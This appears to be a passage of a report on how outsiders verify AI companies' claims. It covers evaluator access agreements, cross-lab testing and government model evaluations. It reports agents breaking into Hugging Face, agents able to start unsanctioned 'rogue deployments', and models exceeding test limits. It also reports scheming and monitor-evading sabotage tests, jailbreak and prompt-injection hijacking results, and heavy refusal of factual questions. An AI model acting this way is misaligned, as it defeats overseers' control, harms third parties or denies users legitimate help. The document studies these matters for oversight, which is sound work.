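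Using hardware from several manufacturers protects the verifier against forged results but makes the host's model more likely to leak. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different kinds of sealed hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. Suppose each of three kinds has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all three are flawed, which would let a cheat forge every result, is about one in 8,000. But the chance that at least one is flawed and leaks the model is about 14 per cent.

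The two sides could instead design a device together, publish the plans and agree on every part. This is much easier for a power meter or a simple network monitor than for an AI chip with billions of components. Baker and colleagues want open, highly vetted designs for chips' security features, and a way to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its published design. Neither is ready for the leading AI chips.

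Once a design exists, random selection can catch individual devices that differ from it. Suppose the verifier delivers 20 power meters. The host picks ten at random, takes them apart and discards them, then installs the other ten. If three of the 20 contain a hidden transmitter, the host has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 50 per cent. The verifier could seal the installed meters and later choose some to take apart, to check whether the host had altered them. The host would want to erase the meters' memory first, which might also erase signs of tampering.

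Random selection does little to catch a flaw in the design, because every device would have it. The selected devices would all match, and someone would still have to understand the design well enough to notice the flaw.

Equipment causes the least trouble when it never handles the secret. In the warhead test, the inspector may examine every reading because the readings reveal nothing secret. A cryptographic proof has the same advantage, with each side using its own computer. A power meter is slightly worse because its readings can reveal something about the host's work. Experts disagree sharply about mechanisms built into the computing hardware. The UN board reports that estimates for a version states could use with one another range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility."

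### Which claims a rival could check today

A rival could already ask a service for a proof that it runs a particular published model, at least for models of the size Solberg tested, if the service were willing to run the whole-number version of the model. The rival would not have to trust anyone's hardware or enter the host's building.

Sealed hardware could let competing companies in the same country check a fixed test score, or confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use. The companies could reasonably decide to trust the chip manufacturer, and a court could punish one that broke into the device. Checking the largest models this way may require more engineering first. Hostile governments would find such a result useful as evidence, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty between them. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state.

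Checking how much compute a training run used, or whether it used banned data, would require a computing cluster that both sides trust, and nobody has built one for rivals. Until someone does, a rival must rely on chip counts and outside sensors, or trust someone the host allows to read its records.

Checking some claims would require such a person even if all the equipment worked. Verifiers can use an information barrier only to answer a question that both sides wrote down beforehand. Someone who wants to know why a model stopped mentioning deception halfway through training has to read the records, talk to staff and follow up on whatever looks strange. Nobody can say in advance which documents this will involve or reduce the answer to pass or fail. A host would be most reluctant to give a rival this kind of access.

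## What access and independence have outside evaluators had at AI companies?

AI companies have gradually given a few outside evaluators the kind of access they would be most reluctant to give a rival, including internal records and conversations with staff. Most of the increase in access came in 2026.

METR's list of its own evaluations begins in March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the testers' caution that they would need to test the final version of GPT-4, and train it further themselves, before anyone could reliably judge its dangerous abilities. METR described its early work with these companies as informal pilots and said it did not yet have the formal access commitments it thought evaluators needed.

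METR's list had grown to 15 reports by September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 and without company involvement on the other three, all of which covered Chinese models with published weights. It could evaluate closed models only when a company invited it.

Other testers worked on similar terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. The company wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such assessments are meant to confirm its safety claims or provide more evidence about them.

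Tests of this kind became less adequate as companies found new uses for their models. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many early evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering a user. Developers now also use models inside their own companies before release, as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst failures could happen during this internal use. The danger also depends on company procedures, such as whether the company monitors every agent. An outsider who receives a finished model shortly before its release cannot examine the internal use or the procedures.

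METR began to examine procedures by reviewing companies' own risk assessments. For a METR review published in October 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might carry out sabotage. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text, and METR's review discussed what the public version left out. This gave readers of the public version some outside help in judging the omissions, but METR was still checking an argument that Anthropic had written.

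### METR's risk report on four companies

METR chose the questions itself in its next large project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote a public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections, but had no right to approve it.

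METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them hard to shut down. The companies are unlikely to have welcomed this conclusion, so its publication is some evidence that METR had editorial independence.

METR also listed considerable limits to that independence. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. METR said its need for good working relationships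 had influenced these choices.

A right to leave an assessment silently does a different kind of damage from a right to edit the report. In a hypothetical assessment of 100 companies, 20 have a serious problem, and the assessor catches 14 of them and raises no false alarms. If all the reports are published, the public sees 14 warnings and 86 clean reports, six of which are wrong. If ten of the 14 companies that were caught leave before publication, the public sees only four warnings. A clean report still has about a 7 per cent chance of being wrong, but the industry looks much safer than it is.

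If those ten companies could instead edit their warnings into clean reports, there would be 96 clean reports, of which 16 (about 17 per cent) would be wrong. METR's terms mostly prevented such editing, but a fifth company could still have started the process and withdrawn without the public knowing.

The improvement also did not apply to all of METR's work. A month later, OpenAI again had the right to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

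### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate.

OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. According to Reuters, this grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have had to base their report on incomplete evidence. They could also ask only about gaps they noticed.

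The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong and overconfident.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that they had drafted and redacted the report partly with a fear that it might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after a serious incident. Because this fear was about future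 access to other companies, a ban on payments from OpenAI would not have removed it.

METR and Redwood took part in a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. But OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

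OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose those redactions. Some secrecy was reasonable, because a full description of how to evade the monitoring would help people evade it. But if evaluators can't say that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers may mistake a thin summary for a complete account.

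### The argument over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to embed outside evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have editorial independence.

But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic appeared to have moved on from that demand in its talks with some evaluators by 8 October.

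Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, Anthropic kept the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

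According to Reuters' sources, the companies worried most that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would cause problems in such a small field. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who has seen how both companies monitor their agents can more easily notice what one of them lacks.

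Attackers can also steal secrets from evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, a company has reason to check an evaluator's security before sharing anything valuable.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, publication without long delays, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

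### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, and OpenAI's four agreements followed on 16 November. One is with Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with METR | OpenAI with Transluce | OpenAI with Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
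| **Subject** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring system | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| **People and time** | Six people, in place by 15 October | Six people for four months | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Six weeks from early December | Embedded interpretability researchers |
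| **Systems** | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | "Deep access" to models and systems, in Goodfire's words |
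| **Staff** | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo Research may suggest others | Discussions as the work requires, according to OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | Discussions as the work requires, according to OpenAI |
| **Publication** | Without Anthropic's approval | Two public reports | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | A public report covering released models only; a board committee gets the full version | Some findings as the work proceeds |
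| **Redaction** | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions | Confidential information |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It may earn those rewards by cheating, so this kind of training is an obvious place to look for the behaviors that worry METR and Apollo Research.

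Anthropic offers outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The highest level adds employee-like access.

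SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, has the lowest level of access and freedom to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more of both afterwards. There are good reasons to start small with a new evaluator, but an evaluator hoping for more access and freedom also has a reason to avoid annoying the company that grants them, especially while that company still approves its reports.

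Anthropic has published its own standards for evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions: the expertise to notice when a test has failed, economic and operational independence, enough access to see how the company trained and safeguarded its models, and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms do not meet the condition on freedom to publish.

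### Choosing the evaluators

The companies chose the evaluators in all five agreements. Experts told Reuters that this threatened independence. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to agree, since auditors there reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them. The reputations of METR and Apollo Research may protect against the most obvious abuse, because a glowing report from an unknown firm would probably convince few people. But a company can still choose, from several respected organisations, the one least likely to investigate a particular weakness.

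OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Arms control treaties also give the inspected country a say in which inspectors may come, but the country cannot choose a different inspecting body.

Evaluators' freedom to choose what to investigate also varies. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had said that outsiders would ideally have about as much access to code and computing systems as an employee studying the same questions. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the foundation that oversees the company.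 Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Such a record helps readers judge refusals. They may find it reasonable for OpenAI to withhold one log because it contains a customer's data, but they would be more suspicious if it withheld every log from the same month.

### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Employees can tell evaluators which records to ask for, and Von Arx said they also help outsiders find their own blind spots.

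Under Apollo Research's terms, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts its team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to others. But an employee who wants to report something that managers are hiding would have to let the company know about the conversation first, and might decide to keep quiet. Interviewing people on an approved list would therefore be a poor way to find a secret training run, even if they all answered honestly.

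According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research must also get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming any information from these conversations, or establish it independently, before publishing it. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but a true report from an employee may stay private if the proof is in files that the team cannot see. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

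At Anthropic, employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, except for the excluded categories. This makes accidental discoveries more likely. For instance, someone might mention over lunch that a test stopped working in March, and METR could then ask for that test's records. The two companies seem to differ more in how freely employees can share information than in their rules on publication.

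### What the evaluators can publish

Both companies can redact confidential information. Anthropic's categories are narrower and fixed in advance, which should reduce disputes over redactions if METR finds something embarrassing. But commercial secrets are often relevant to safety. For example, the way a company rewards its model during training may be valuable to a competitor and may also explain why the model deceives people.

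A right to describe redactions helps readers judge how much to trust a conclusion when they can't see the evidence for it. Apollo Research calls its version "meta-transparency", which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot. METR's right at Anthropic goes further because METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

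Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn nothing directly from this pilot about the models that worry Apollo Research most, those a company uses before outsiders know about them. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings and can act on them, but a regulator relying on the public version could not tell whether the internal model had done worse than the released ones.

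### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers said OpenAI's agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Transluce also said its access during its own pilot was not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation and set different terms for each assessor.

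OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had picked credible partners without being forced to, but thought the result clearly did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to its White House Accord commitments without mentioning the pledge.

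Both sides can be right, because evaluators can have deep access to a few selected subjects and still have much less access than an employee. OpenAI may well expand the programme, but the November agreements did not meet the standard Altman originally set.

The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". That job left him well informed about how OpenAI treated evaluators, though he may also resent losing it. The employees' fears do not show why OpenAI dismissed them.

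In early December, Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed its safety pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

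The terms announced in November left room for such a dispute. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that the terms limited access to agreed claims, models and periods, and let OpenAI withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it withheld something for that reason or for a permitted one. At least the disagreement became public during the pilot. With a silent exit or a strict confidentiality agreement, the public might have learned of it much later or not at all.

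### Money and staff

METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That funding should make it easier for METR to refuse bad terms, but it still needs companies to give it access.

Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Evaluators usually need this kind of support because they have to run tests inside the company, but it gives the company control over how much testing they can afford. A published computing budget would let readers see whether cost had limited the tests.

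Other evaluators have commercial interests. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is part of the consulting company Accenture. At OpenAI, Goodfire's main audience is the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a possible purchase by the host is still a conflict of interest that an audience should know about. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for assessors, with a section on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

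Small teams also limit what outside evaluators can do. The three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 person-days on site. Apollo Research's six people could put about 500 working days into their four-month pilot, which is far more but still tiny compared with the work of a frontier company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory. They will have to read a large volume of internal documents while designing their own tests, so some things will go unreviewed.

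Krell is surely right if an audit means checking everything. Six people can do much better with a narrow question, such as whether monitoring covered every agent in a particular month, or with a random sample of records. A clean report from a team this size should list the questions the team examined, because it reveals little about any others.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Krell points out that bank examiners work in larger teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. They also represent a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot replace them with another firm. METR's staff also work inside the company, but they are there by agreement and have less power than bank examiners.

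### Government institutes

The American and British government institutes do not depend on fees from the companies they test, and they can draw on government knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But their access has grown largely through voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in 2024 OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) early access to its next frontier model. Altman presented this as a way to improve evaluation methods.

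Outside testing can uncover problems that neither the evaluator nor the developer was looking for, as happened in 2026. OpenAI reports that UK AISI began a routine evaluation of hacking ability on 25 July, using controlled networks designed to resemble real ones. On 3 August, the institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the limits of the test. In response, OpenAI planned clearer rules for reporting incidents and a meeting of government institutes, independent evaluators and other developers.

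The company received the institute's finding within ten days of the start of the test, which helps it fix a problem. A regulator or the public would also need to hear about the finding, but a government institute may have reasons to wait, such as security or the wish to keep receiving early models. Financial independence from the company therefore does not guarantee an independent public report. A law could make an institute less reliant on companies' goodwill, but would also make it more dependent on the politicians who controlled its powers.

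### What companies have to do

Most of the access described so far depends on promises. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* discusses Anthropic's programme alongside this commitment, and OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its own programme. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the one-page document does not specify how evaluators should work, so a company could hire an auditor, grant very little access and still claim to have complied.

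Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. This makes it harder for large developers to avoid outside scrutiny altogether, but they still commission the audits themselves. The revenue threshold also exempts small companies, including any that train a dangerous model before they earn much from it.

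AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage that works on AI auditing, supported the bill. MINT Research describes a pilot at Google DeepMind that gives auditors one way to get secure access. Google staff said the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Keeping the prompts hidden from the company protects the evaluator's independence in a way that a promise about publication does not, but it does not help an evaluator learn what happened during training.

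In 2025, one California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and another, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with the state. Such rules could exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, much as American supervision of financial auditors did after Enron, but developers might still choose the most lenient approved auditor.

According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce documents that it would refuse to show an invited evaluator. But lawsuits are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor substitute for checking a model before release.

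The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to do the work, so a developer in Europe could have to accept an evaluator it did not choose.

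## What happens when rival developers and governments test each other's models?

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August they published the results together. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI laboratories. Both companies reported that the models were already public, although Fortune (2026) later wrote that the testing took place before release.

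### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's models through the developer API, so it had much the same access as a paying customer. Each also relaxed some filters on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. Access was slightly uneven. OpenAI's report quotes the reasoning Claude wrote before answering, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning.

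*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used its own model as the investigator. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user in more than a thousand long conversations. Claude also scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model was being tested. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, more readily than Anthropic expected if their opening instructions encouraged it, and a simple direct request was usually enough.

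Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Of all the models tested from both companies, only o3 did not struggle with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). In a test of whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, though Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well each model could use the tools provided. These findings are more believable because they went against Anthropic's interest, but Anthropic also had some reason to go easy on OpenAI, which was about to publish a report on Claude.

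The good result for o3 depended partly on the method. In another set of tests, where a Claude model chose what to look for and ran 50 investigations of each model, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

OpenAI found that Claude was the best of the models at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude did less well on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and was most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. On factual questions without web access, Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. This kept its error rate very low, but in a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers.

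OpenAI also tested for scheming in 13 scenarios that it had designed with Apollo Research, running each one 100 times. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies. But a model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 would have the same average as a model that schemed in 7.7 per cent of runs in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model's scheming rate stayed below certain thresholds.

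### How a fair tester can still get it wrong

Both companies warned against exact comparisons, and their reasons show how a rival could make a competitor's model look bad by accident. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built and tuned for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, almost certainly because of that software. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

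OpenAI's automatic grader also sometimes marked a safe answer as a failure, typically when a model steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing outright. It made this mistake more often with Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on the main jailbreak test.

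That test asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each, or roughly 1,200 prompts. Suppose two models answer all of them safely, but the grader wrongly fails 2 per cent of one model's answers and 5 per cent of the other's. The first model would appear to fail 24 times and the second 60 times. If the second model is a competitor's, the testers may not bother to read those 60 answers. OpenAI did check its results and published its doubts, but a company that wanted a regulator to withdraw its competitor's model might have reported the initial failure count without checking it.

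The companies shared their results with each other before publication to reduce the chance of misunderstandings. This was sensible, but it also let each company object to awkward findings, and readers can't tell whether either report changed as a result.

OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and that the more novel tests covered unusual subjects such as whistleblowing by models. Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety work because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. It thought publishing tests for anyone to use would be easier to scale. Both companies have since released several newer generations of models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

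Four weeks before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Wired's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, dates the decision to 29 July. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5, and that this broke its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that its access was for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

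The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic continued to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A developer can therefore refuse a rival ordinary use of its product and still let the rival test it. But the developer decides which uses count as testing, and the distinction is hard to make. For example, a difficult programming task may reveal both whether a model could help a hacker and what the rival's own coding product lacks.

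### CAISI and DeepSeek

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported tests of three DeepSeek models. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every one. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

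The security findings were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions while it worked for someone else. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those on the leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

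In the announcement, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, drew a much broader conclusion. He said the evaluation of American and "adversary AI" showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Jailbreak tests on three models from one company cannot establish that about foreign AI in general. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) used the phrase "adversary AI" in its second sentence, so readers saw the political framing before the test results. That is unfortunate for CAISI, because anyone with enough computing power can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the jailbreak test without having to trust Lutnick.

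Outsiders' tests are often the only public evidence about Chinese models' safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for just 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 models had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis did not give comparable figures for American developers.

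### The 2026 evaluations

CAISI took more precautions against bias in its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and used the settings that DeepSeek recommended. It ran the model on cloud computers, so DeepSeek could not watch the tests. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result that did not suit the American side. In 2025, it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than comparable American ones.

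CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind still depended on how it combined the tests. The scores below are for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 34 |
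| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 3 |

CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek is 20 points behind in a simple average of the fields, but only about 14 points behind if the nine benchmarks count equally, because three of them are in mathematics, where DeepSeek does well. CAISI used a statistical model instead of a simple average, but the weights affect that result too. Both weightings are reasonable, so a tester could favor a particular result by choosing between them, without falsifying anything.

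Two of the three large gaps are on tests whose questions are not public, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. One explanation is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the American company Scale AI gives this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. The article describes a chemistry test that Scale built with CAISI under the centre's new name. But keeping the questions secret also prevents a sceptic in Beijing from checking whether PortBench is fair. CAISI could show the questions to an evaluator that both countries trusted, if they could find one.

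In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and shortly before the deadline for publishing its weights. They could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and never took full control of the target. The best American models averaged 76 per cent and took full control in about 20 of the 41 cases.

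The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, there was about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten attempts would fail, and the institutes might then have reported that Kimi K3 could not complete the attack.

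Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the institutes did not name the American models behind the average, which makes the comparison hard for outsiders to repeat. The comparison is also a better measure of ability than of the danger from the public products, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the institutes had turned off system-level safeguards on the American models. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

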